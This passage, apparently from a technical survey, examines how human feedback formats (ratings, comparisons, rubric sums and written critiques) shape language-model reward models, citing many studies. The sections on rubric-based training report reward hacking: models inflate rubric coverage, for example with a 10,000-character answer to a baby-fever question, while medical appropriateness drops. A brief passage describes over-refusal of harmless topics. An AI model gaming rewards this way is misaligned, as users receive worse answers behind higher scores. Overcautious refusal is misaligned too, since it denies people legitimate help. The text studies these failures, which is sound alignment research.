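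A 2025 study by Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues found that the format also matters for AI judges. They rewrote weaker responses to add superficial features that AI judges tend to favor, such as an assertive tone. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared responses, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately. Comparing responses side by side seems to magnify any difference that a judge likes, including ones that shouldn't count. This is a warning for developers who use AI feedback, but it doesn't show that human annotators are as easy to mislead.

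### Reward models trained and tested in each format

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, then tested the picks against responses from an OpenAI model on 553 new prompts. All the training data came from GPT-3.5 because the human dataset was too small.

When people compared the responses, unassisted Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated each response separately, the two reward models gave almost the same improvement, 5 and 4.3 points.

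The table shows how many percentage points the reward model trained on comparisons was ahead of the one trained on ratings. The rows for GPT-3.5 come from a version with smaller reward models.

| Judge | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| GPT-3.5, ratings converted to pairs before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that testing in a given format favors the model trained in that format. The results for GPT-3.5 clearly support this, and the last row shows that the difference comes from the answers, not the training loss. For human judges, a lead of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude from the human results that an advantage of almost six points disappeared when people rated the responses instead of comparing them.

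The two reward models were trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons, and people then judged the output, so the human results may not hold for models trained on human ratings and comparisons. The crossover is strongest where GPT-3.5 supplied both the training feedback and the final judgments, as one would expect if the reward models had learned its peculiarities.

HelpSteer2-Preference provides better data on this. Wang and colleagues collected human comparisons of responses that people had already rated, so that they could train both kinds of reward model on the same responses. The best model of each kind scored nearly the same on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. If the format of the test mattered as much as Bansal and colleagues found, models trained on ratings should have been at a disadvantage on these pairs. Perhaps the format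 matters less when one response is clearly better, as is often the case in such benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had also dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, which are probably the ones where ratings and comparisons would conflict.

### Combining the two formats

Most published studies favor comparisons over ratings, according to Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, but ratings are far more abundant. Their method uses both by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$ and $r_0$ is the score of the imaginary one, the probability of a rating $t$ is

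$$P(t \mid y) \;\propto\; g(t)\, e^{\,t\,(r(y) - r_0)}$$

where $g(t)$ describes how often people would give each rating to a response that scores exactly $r_0$. If the only ratings are a thumbs-up, coded as ½, and a thumbs-down, coded as −½, and both are equally common at $r_0$, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. The method estimates $r_0$ along with the other scores.

This works only if the same $r(y)$ determines both kinds of answer, which is procedure invariance again. The model cannot represent a response that loses comparisons but gets better ratings. Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time but, when they see each response alone, give a thumbs-up to B 70% of the time and to A only 50%. The fitted scores must rank one above the other. With 100 comparisons and no prior assumptions about the scores, A ranks first if the developer has fewer than 200 ratings of each response,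 and B ranks first if there are more. So the cheaper format may determine the order because the developer can afford more of it.

Fageot and colleagues found in simulations that, on a fixed budget, mixing ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone when ranking the top responses correctly matters most and the algorithm chooses which responses to compare. But the simulations assume that each person has a single score for each response, so they can't test whether real people have one.

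Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, make the same assumption and work out when to ask each question. They use thumbs ratings first to separate the good candidates from the bad, then comparisons to rank the good ones. Starting with comparisons would waste many of them on pairs of poor candidates. They also warn that an algorithm can overvalue ratings, because ratings carry information about the candidates' average quality, which doesn't help to choose among them.

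If people's preferences depend on the format, rating responses first and comparing only those that pass can eliminate a response whose strengths show only beside an alternative. The dictionary with the torn cover might be rejected in the first round, although most people would have preferred it in the second. A developer could reduce this risk by setting a low passing score for the first round.

Wang and colleagues combine the formats by training a reward model first on ratings and then on comparisons. Their best model trained this way scored 94.1% on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024. When the formats conflict, the later comparisons can overwrite what the model learned from ratings, so this method also implicitly gives one format priority.

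Another option is to combine the questions on one screen. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces with 360 people, who guided an algorithm toward better text summaries or photo colors. They recommend showing several options and letting people place them on a labeled scale, with ties and an "I don't know" option. An annotator using this scale can't contradict herself, because the positions give both the order and the distances. But she still sees the options together, and in the data of Bansal and colleagues, ratings made side by side differed from separate ratings as much as comparisons did. The interface may therefore only hide the conflict between ratings and comparisons.

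### Whether either format deserves priority

The conflict matters to the developer even if people have no fixed preference to get wrong and construct one when asked, because the developer still has to train on one set of answers or on some mixture. The conflict doesn't show which answer to correct. Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed 11 students about their inconsistent answers, and nine changed something, which suggests that most people accept the demand for consistency once someone points out the conflict. This doesn't show that their revised answers were closer to what they valued, especially as the experimenter was pushing them to revise.

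The best argument for ratings is that a user normally sees a single reply. If one reply is slightly warmer than another, but nobody could tell without seeing both, the difference probably doesn't help the user. Training on comparisons would still reward the warmer reply, and reinforcement learning could then make the model warmer and warmer. A trivial difference can also decide a comparison when two replies are otherwise alike.

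The same fact supports using comparisons when a difference matters whether or not the user notices it. A patient who gets the smooth answer, which lists only two side effects, may be satisfied with it and still be harmed by a third. The patient's rating would miss the omission, but a comparison with the other answer might reveal it. Comparisons, or ratings by someone who already knows what a complete answer contains, therefore seem better for judging accuracy and omissions. Separate ratings seem better for tone and layout, which matter mostly through their effect on the reader. Sorting qualities this way takes judgment, and people will disagree about some of them, such as kindness to the writer of a short story, which could go in either group.

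A developer can measure how much the choice of format matters by having the same annotators both rate and compare the same replies, in random order and some days apart, and repeat some of the judgments in each format. The repeats show how often annotators contradict themselves when the question stays the same. If their ratings and comparisons conflict more often than that, the format is affecting the result, and the developer can compare the qualities of the winning replies in each format.

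## Scoring attributes separately and adding them up

A developer who suspects that overall judgments mix up accuracy and charm can ask about each quality on its own. An annotator might score a reply for helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and brevity, or check it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The developer then has several numbers per reply, but training needs one. The usual solution is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

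$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(x,y)$$

where $a_k$ is the score on attribute $k$. The question assumes that people can judge attributes one at a time. The sum also assumes that an extra point on one attribute is worth the same whatever the other scores are, and that enough points on one attribute can make up for a shortfall on another.

### From several scores to one reward

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach. Annotators read answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, then added the models' outputs, weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

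Annotators compared answers from a model trained on separate attributes with answers from a model trained by ordinary RLHF on pairwise preferences, using 200 test questions. They preferred the first model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first model's advantage in completeness was clearer, at 19.5% to 9.5%.

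The weights had a large effect on the answers. Doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, with the others unchanged, made the average answer about a third shorter. It also reduced the share of sentences that the accuracy model passed from 86% to 76%, although nobody had decided to make accuracy less important. Rewarding relevance discouraged background material, which the language model had mostly been taking from reliable passages.

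Rubrics let the weights vary with the prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a reference answer to each prompt and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Another language model checks each response against them. In one version, the labels become weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Human annotators no longer judge the responses, so human values enter only through the reference answers and the people who chose the weights.

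Weights can also come from preference data or correlations among criteria, or they can change during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). The same paper points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge scores responses 0.9 or 0.1 on accuracy, depending on whether they meet the criterion, but 0.6 or 0.4 on tone. With equal weights, accuracy then counts four times as much as tone.

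A developer can also put a threshold on some criteria, so that a response that fails any of them gets no reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels all other credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional, and a developer could put thresholds on the essential ones. Decision theorists call such rules non-compensatory, whereas a weighted sum is compensatory because strength on one attribute can offset weakness on another.

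The three replies to the user with the short story show how much this choice matters. X scored 3 for accuracy, 2 for kindness and 1 for brevity. In the same order, Y scored 1, 3 and 2, and Z scored 2, 1 and 3.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | All tie |
| Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 | X |
| Half the weight on kindness, because the writer sounds anxious | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 | Y |
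| Zero if accuracy is below 2, otherwise equal weights | 2 | 0 | 2 | X and Z tie |

If the weights add up to 1, X beats Y exactly when accuracy has more than a third of the weight, Y beats Z when kindness does, and Z beats X when brevity does. To match the annotator with circular preferences, each attribute would need less than a third of the weight, which is impossible.

### The condition for a weighted sum

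In 1960, Gérard Debreu worked out when preferences can be written as a sum, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook made the result a standard tool for decision analysts. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if a person's ranking of options that differ only in that group doesn't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If this is true of every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

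Debreu proved that for complete, transitive and continuous preferences over at least three attributes that matter, mutual preferential independence holds exactly when some functions $v_k$ represent the preferences as

$$v_1(a_1) + v_2(a_2) + \dots + v_n(a_n)$$

The theorem needs a further condition when there are only two attributes. It also doesn't justify adding up the raw scores. Besides independence, a weighted sum of raw scores requires each $v_k$ to be a straight line, so that going from 1 to 2 on accuracy is worth as much as going from 2 to 3.

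#### Confident wording

Confidence is an attribute that fails the condition. Confident wording makes a correct answer more useful and a wrong answer more dangerous. Suppose an annotator values the four combinations like this:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The first row requires a positive weight on confidence and the second requires a negative one, so no fixed weight fits both. If the four combinations are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight is zero, and confidence has no effect on the reward model's score. If 80% of both the confident and the hedged answers are correct, the best-fitting weight is +0.6. The reward model then scores confident wording higher in all answers, including the wrong ones, where the annotator most objects to it.

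The developer can repair the formula by adding a term for the combination. With correctness $a$ and confidence $c$ each scored 0 or 1, the reward $1 + 2a - c + 2ac$ gives all four values. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and someone has to guess which combinations matter. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes ordinary rubric sums for ignoring such dependencies and replaces the flat list of criteria with a graph of how they are related. An older approach, the Choquet integral, assigns a weight to every set of attributes as well as to each single attribute. Murofushi, in *Choquet 積分モデルと多属性効用理論*, reports that the weight of each set equals the sum of its attributes' weights exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

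Another repair is to change the attribute. "The wording is as confident as the evidence allows" is good whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can have a fixed positive weight. But an annotator can't score it without working out how strong the evidence is, so she is no longer judging one attribute at a time. Wu and colleagues built a similar dependency into their instructions, which told annotators not to check facts in passages they had already marked as irrelevant.

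#### Averages over many replies

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over many replies, which requires an even stronger condition. Suppose half of one model's replies are accurate and kind and the other half are neither. Half of another model's replies are accurate but harsh, and the other half are kind but wrong. Both models are accurate half the time and kind half the time, so any weighted sum gives them the same average reward. A person might well prefer the first model because it fully helps half its users, or the second because every user gets something.

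*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines independence as indifference between pairs of gambles like these two models, and shows that utility is a sum over the attributes when independence holds. It also notes that most rating procedures depend on independence for their validity, often implicitly. The usual attribute questions don't cover such gambles, so developers have no direct evidence that independence holds.

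### What training does with a sum of criteria

Rubrics seem to improve training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, when trained with rubrics than when trained on a judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. But HealthBench is also graded by rubric, which may favor models trained on rubrics. The relative gain on a multiple-choice science test was up to 7%.

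The best version had a judge read the whole rubric and give a single overall score, so these results don't support the weighted sum in particular. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums easier to control but potentially brittle. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

One of their examples shows how adding up scores can go wrong. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall. With the weights above, a response that explains everything well but never says how much to give would score 81%. A response that gives the formula and the right dose, avoids the pitfall and stops there would score 55%.

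*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as a claim about relative importance that a panel of experts can check. One of its measures is the largest share of the score a response can keep after failing a single criterion the panel considers core. For the bicarbonate rubric, that share would be at least 81% if the panel considered the dose core, as it surely would.

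#### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether training exploits this weakness. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts and used an AI judge to score its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of HealthBench's detailed criteria that the answers satisfied. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer got the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

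| How the criteria became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each counted only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

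Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Adding one more relevant item to the untrained model's answers, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

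Part of the problem is that criteria with equal weights are not equally hard to meet. Suppose the model makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time and meets each of two routine criteria 90% of the time. With equal weights, a small improvement on any of the three raises the sum by the same amount, and the routine ones are easier to improve. If the model instead gets credit only for meeting all three, and success on one doesn't affect the others, an improvement in the emergency decision is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, while an improvement on a routine criterion is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. A developer could also give the emergency decision a weight large enough to outrank everything else, but the one reweighting in the table made no difference.

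Grouping can also reduce how much the model learns. When the researchers put all the criteria for a prompt into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches compared in training, so the model learned nothing from those batches. Partial credit within groups also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. They claim only that scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results does damage.

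#### Missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they attribute it to the contents of the rubrics. In their medical experiment, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something. Only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

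The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring them as a whole recovered 38%, so missing criteria could account for much of the rest. The effect also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing, and the researchers don't know why. Both papers rely on AI judges for most of their evidence, so physicians reading the same answers might see larger or smaller losses.

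### Halo effects, cutoffs and protected values

Even if a weighted sum were the right formula, people's scores might not be the separate judgments it requires. An overall impression can influence ratings of particular qualities, a tendency Edward Thorndike called the halo effect. In 1920, he reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent assessments.

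Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. Most denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

When a halo effect influences several attribute scores, adding them counts the same impression more than once. If an annotator likes a reply's tone and gives it an extra half point on each of three attributes, tone adds 1.5 points to the total even though it isn't one of the attributes. A halo also makes weights hard to learn from data, because when all the attribute scores rise and fall together, many different weights predict overall preference about equally well. Correlated scores don't prove there is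 a halo, since careful writers may produce replies that are both accurate and clear. A better test is to vary only one quality, such as tone, and see whether the accuracy ratings change. Asking different annotators about different attributes would also help, because one person's liking for a reply couldn't then inflate every score.

#### Choosing without trade-offs

People also make choices without trading attributes off. In Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, a person picks one desirable feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it, until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked first. Someone choosing an apartment this way might reject everything above a certain rent and never learn that one of the rejected apartments was ideal in every other respect.

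A weighted sum can sometimes imitate such rules. For example, a rule might rank replies by accuracy, use kindness to break ties, and use brevity to break any ties that remain. If each attribute is scored 1, 2 or 3, weights of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce that ranking. But the gaps between the total scores are arbitrary. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 give the same ranking and would push the language model much harder toward accuracy.

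#### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse trade-offs for moral reasons. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described protected values, which people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. For example, someone might hold that no economic benefit could justify driving a species to extinction. To people with protected values, one violation often seems about as bad as many, and they tend to get angry when someone suggests a trade.

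Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that even thinking about such a trade can seem wrong. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a large sum on saving a child's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

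A rubric with a veto seems to fit protected values better than a sum does. An annotator who believes that an AI model should never help with a poisoning wouldn't accept that a clear, well-organized answer makes up for the harm, but a sum that gives harmlessness a weight of 0.3 implies that high enough scores on other attributes can.

But these refusals are often less absolute than they sound. In experiments that Baron and Sarah Leshner published in 2000, people who had endorsed a protected value frequently accepted a trade-off when the harm was small or improbable. Their refusals also became less absolute when they thought of counterexamples. Tetlock's work suggests that people accept some forbidden trades more readily when these are presented as one life for another rather than a life for money.

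A developer who takes every "never" literally could end up with a model that refuses to discuss household chemicals because of a tiny risk of misuse, which many of the same annotators would dislike. If the developer instead gives every "never" a large but finite weight, the model may cross limits that some annotators meant as absolute whenever the benefits are large enough. Asking annotators about a few cases with small harms and large benefits would help distinguish those who mean "never" from those who mean "hardly ever".

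### One overall judgment and a stated criterion

An annotator who answers "Which response is better?" doesn't have to state how much weight each quality gets. She can let confidence count for one answer and against another, or let a single quality rule an answer out when the case calls for it. This may be why a judge's single score worked better than a sum of separate scores in both *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But each annotator still decides how much each quality counts, and the developer sees only the resulting judgment.

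In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets partly because the criterion for judging is unclear. A doctor and a patient who ask the same medical question may need different answers, and the prompt often doesn't show which of them is asking. The paper proposes settling the criterion before asking for a preference.

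They prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most the sum of two parts. One is the error the model would make if given the right criterion, and the other is the difference made by using the wrong one. For example, X might lead Y by 2 points on accuracy and trail by 1 on kindness. A model that predicts both figures exactly, but uses kindness when the annotator was judging accuracy, gets the gap wrong by 3 points, and more comparisons on kindness would not reduce that error.

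To test whether reward models use a stated criterion, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response changes with the criterion. In one, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favors discussion of the effect on the food industry. A model that doesn't use the criterion can do no better than chance on these pairs. Existing models generally did better when given the criterion but sometimes didn't use it fully. After training on these examples, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B at judging by a stated criterion. The researchers had designed the examples to be easy once the criterion was known, so real cases are probably harder.

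Specifying the criterion also seems to help people. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better overall. Their reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences matched the annotators' choice 57.2% of the time. But two annotators can agree that X is more accurate and Y is kinder and still disagree about which one to send, because they weigh accuracy and kindness differently.

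Whoever writes the criterion takes over part of the annotator's judgment. Pitis and colleagues note that, at the extreme, the criterion could be "The preferred response is Y", which would produce perfect agreement but leave annotators nothing to judge. A developer who tells annotators to judge only accuracy effectively gives kindness a weight of zero, but the instruction is at least written down, so other people can object to it.

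A developer could also keep the scores separate and set the weights only when someone uses the model, so that a hospital and a novelist could apply different weights to the same attribute scores. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that training on one fixed weighting makes a model less flexible when its objectives are uncertain or have several dimensions. Gans also shows that building preferences into the model can be better when people find it hard to use the separate outputs, which is probably true of most chatbot users.

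### Priorities that span many prompts

All these methods assume that a reply can be judged without knowing how the model answers other prompts. This is separability applied to prompts instead of attributes, and it fails for anyone who cares about the overall pattern of a model's behavior. Suppose users often ask for stories about doctors, and an annotator wants half of the doctors to be women and half to be men, but has no preference about any particular story. When she has to choose between two versions of a story that differ only in the doctor's gender, the right choice depends on the doctors' genders in all the other stories.

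Flanigan and Si, whose model of conflicting priorities also covers indecision, analyze this problem formally. They imagine that a person considers every way the model might behave on the other prompts and asks which answer would be better here in each case. In the simplest version, there are two stories. If the other story has a male doctor, balance favors a woman in this one, and if it has a female doctor, balance favors a man by exactly the same amount. These considerations cancel, so the desire for balance gives the person no reason to choose either.

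Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if it cancels like this in every comparison. They prove that adding or removing such priorities changes only how noisy a person's choices look, and a learner can't tell that change from ordinary noise. Even with unlimited comparisons, a learner can't find out how much she cares about balance, because any weight short of 100% fits the data equally well. They show that proportionality, equal treatment and concern for the worst off can all be perfectly inseparable.

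Suppose the annotator puts 95% of her weight on balance and 5% on seeing more female doctors. Her choices reflect only the 5%, so the developer concludes that she wants a woman every time. By her own standards, one woman and one man would score 0.975 and two women would score 0.05, on a scale where 1 satisfies both priorities completely. In Flanigan and Si's version, an almost entirely egalitarian person appears to care only about her own family.

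If the desired shares are slightly unequal, the priority does affect her answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose she wants 55% of the doctors to be women, and she measures a rule's failure by squaring the gap between the actual and desired share for each sex and adding the two squares. Choosing a woman lowers that sum by 0.6 when the other story has a man, while choosing a man lowers it by 0.4 when the other story has a woman. On balance, she leans toward a woman in both comparisons. A reward model that scores each story separately fits those answers perfectly and ranks the female doctor higher in both, although two women is far from what she wants.

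The cancellation depends on her giving equal weight to every way the model could behave elsewhere. A real annotator who has noticed that the model nearly always writes male doctors might choose the woman each time to correct the imbalance. Her answers would contain some information about balance, but they would be out of date once training changed the mix, and a developer who kept using them would overcorrect.

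Attribute scores can't solve this, because they rate one story at a time and balance is a property of the whole collection. A developer could show annotators a batch of 20 stories and ask about the batch, but each judgment would take much longer and would still cover only one kind of prompt. The annotator could state her priority in one sentence if the developer gave her somewhere to write it. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities directly and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons, though they leave the details to future work.

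## Written critiques as feedback

A written critique lets an annotator state a priority that spans many replies, such as wanting half of the doctors in a model's stories to be women. For replies to the user with the short story, she can also give a reason ("X is better because it tells the writer the ending doesn't work") or a condition ("Y would be fine for a first draft, but this story is about to go to a publisher"). She can refuse a trade-off ("No amount of warmth makes up for hiding the problem") or name a fault that X, Y and Z share, such as failing to ask which publisher the writer has in mind. A choice or a ranking can't record a shared fault, and a low rating would show only that something was wrong.

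Developers seldom let annotators write critiques however they like. For *HelpSteer3*, an Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of 2 to 10 sentences from more than 7,000 annotators. Each critique had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so it contained a Likert rating. For each response, the researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, and dropped the response if even those ratings were too far apart. They had found that outliers tended to be mistaken, but an annotator who was the only one to notice a serious error would also look like an outlier.

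Any written feedback that is kept has to be turned into a training signal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders the methods for doing this by how much they compress the text, from training on the whole critique to reducing it to a single number.

### Training on revisions

The most direct use of a critique is to revise the response and train the model on the revision. In an early demonstration, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators named the most important shortcoming of a model's summary of a Reddit post. A language model then wrote five revisions and picked the one that seemed to use the feedback best, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on 5,000 of the chosen revisions. Human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained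 on human-written summaries. When a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, the figure rose to 50.8%.

But only 57.4% of the selected revisions fixed the shortcoming that the annotator had named, compared with 30.8% of revisions by a model that wasn't given the critique.

Human editors have the same problem. For *HelpSteer3*, a separate group of annotators rewrote responses to follow the critiques, but at first many of them made the changes they thought were needed instead. The researchers had those edits redone and used the first versions as negative examples. They trained one model to write critiques and another to make the edits, and tested both on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model.

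| Responses | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without a critique | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |

The critiques seem to help on difficult prompts but not on easy ones, where editing without them worked better. The Arena Hard scores each have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the evidence for the benefit on difficult prompts is weak.

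The researchers also trained models on edited responses to about 22,000 prompts. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but the stronger Nvidia model wrote the first drafts, so much of this gain could come from imitating it. The Nvidia model itself rose from 85.0 to 88.4, which is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit of editing. Even that gain isn't due to critiques alone, because a reward model had picked the best of several edited responses to each prompt.

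*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a later method in which a model revises its answer after reading a critique, then learns to give the revised answer to the original prompt without any critique. This works only if the critique was right. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them without judging whether they are right.

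Users write critiques too, when they complain or ask for a change. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a model rewrite its reply in light of the user's next message, then records the rewrite as preferred to the original. This turns the critique into a pairwise comparison that no person made. The method also discards any rewrite that gets a lower numerical reward than the original, even if it makes the change the user asked for.

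### From text to yes-or-no principles

A developer can extract judgments from the critique instead of revising the response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn the *HelpSteer3* critiques into principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't. For example, the model extracts "includes inline comments: no" from a remark that some code would be better with inline comments.

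The researchers chose yes-or-no answers because people disagree about what a 3 out of 5 means. They therefore had to drop the 13.8% of principles that a response had only partly satisfied, since the text didn't show whether "partly" meant 10% or 90%. They also kept a principle only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar. This filter accounted for most of the cut from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and the researchers accepted that it would remove some correct ones. It presumably removes many principles about faults that take expertise to notice, and finding those faults is a good reason to ask for critiques.

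Three volunteers checked whether 126 of the extracted principles were faithful to the critiques. The majority agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time, though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (0.447, where 0 is chance). They did not check how much each principle mattered to the annotator.

The reward model takes a prompt, a response and one principle, and its score is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The researchers compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model scores the better response higher, with "better" judged mostly by correctness.

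| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Principles, with a suitable one for each category of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Principles, with "accuracy of information" for every question | 81.9 | 70.9 |

In the middle row, the researchers supplied the principle that best described each category. When they used accuracy for every category instead, the lead over Bradley–Terry shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench and from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench. So part of the advantage came from the researchers choosing which principle to apply to each category.

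### Reward models that write critiques

Some reward models write their own critique before choosing between two responses. As *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains, the model ends its critique with a verdict, A or B, and the score for A is the log probability that the model assigns to writing "A" at that point. The critique affects training only through this score.

Developers usually train models that critique and compare answers by rewarding correct verdicts, and a model can get half of the verdicts right by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the models' critiques with human ones. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialized model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a model picked the better of two answers about the French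 Revolution, citing that answer's structure, and called both factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

"Flawed" here means that another language model found too little overlap with the core points of the human critique. A reward model that noticed a real fault the human had missed could therefore count as flawed. The version of this measure used in training agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of 49 examples.

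They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques matched the human ones. Because most preference data has no critiques, a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. Without the bonus, the reward model averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks. The paper reports 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is a little under two points. The difference was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot. Across four AI judges, the chatbot trained with the bonus-trained reward model won an average of 52.3% of comparisons, and the other won 39.4%.

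Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail. From 12,000 examples with human critiques, one model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of points with each label, the critique's quality is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

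The list-writing model then applies what it learned to 48,000 pairs labeled only with a choice. Li and colleagues report improvements over all their baselines, including the Alibaba method, on seven benchmarks.

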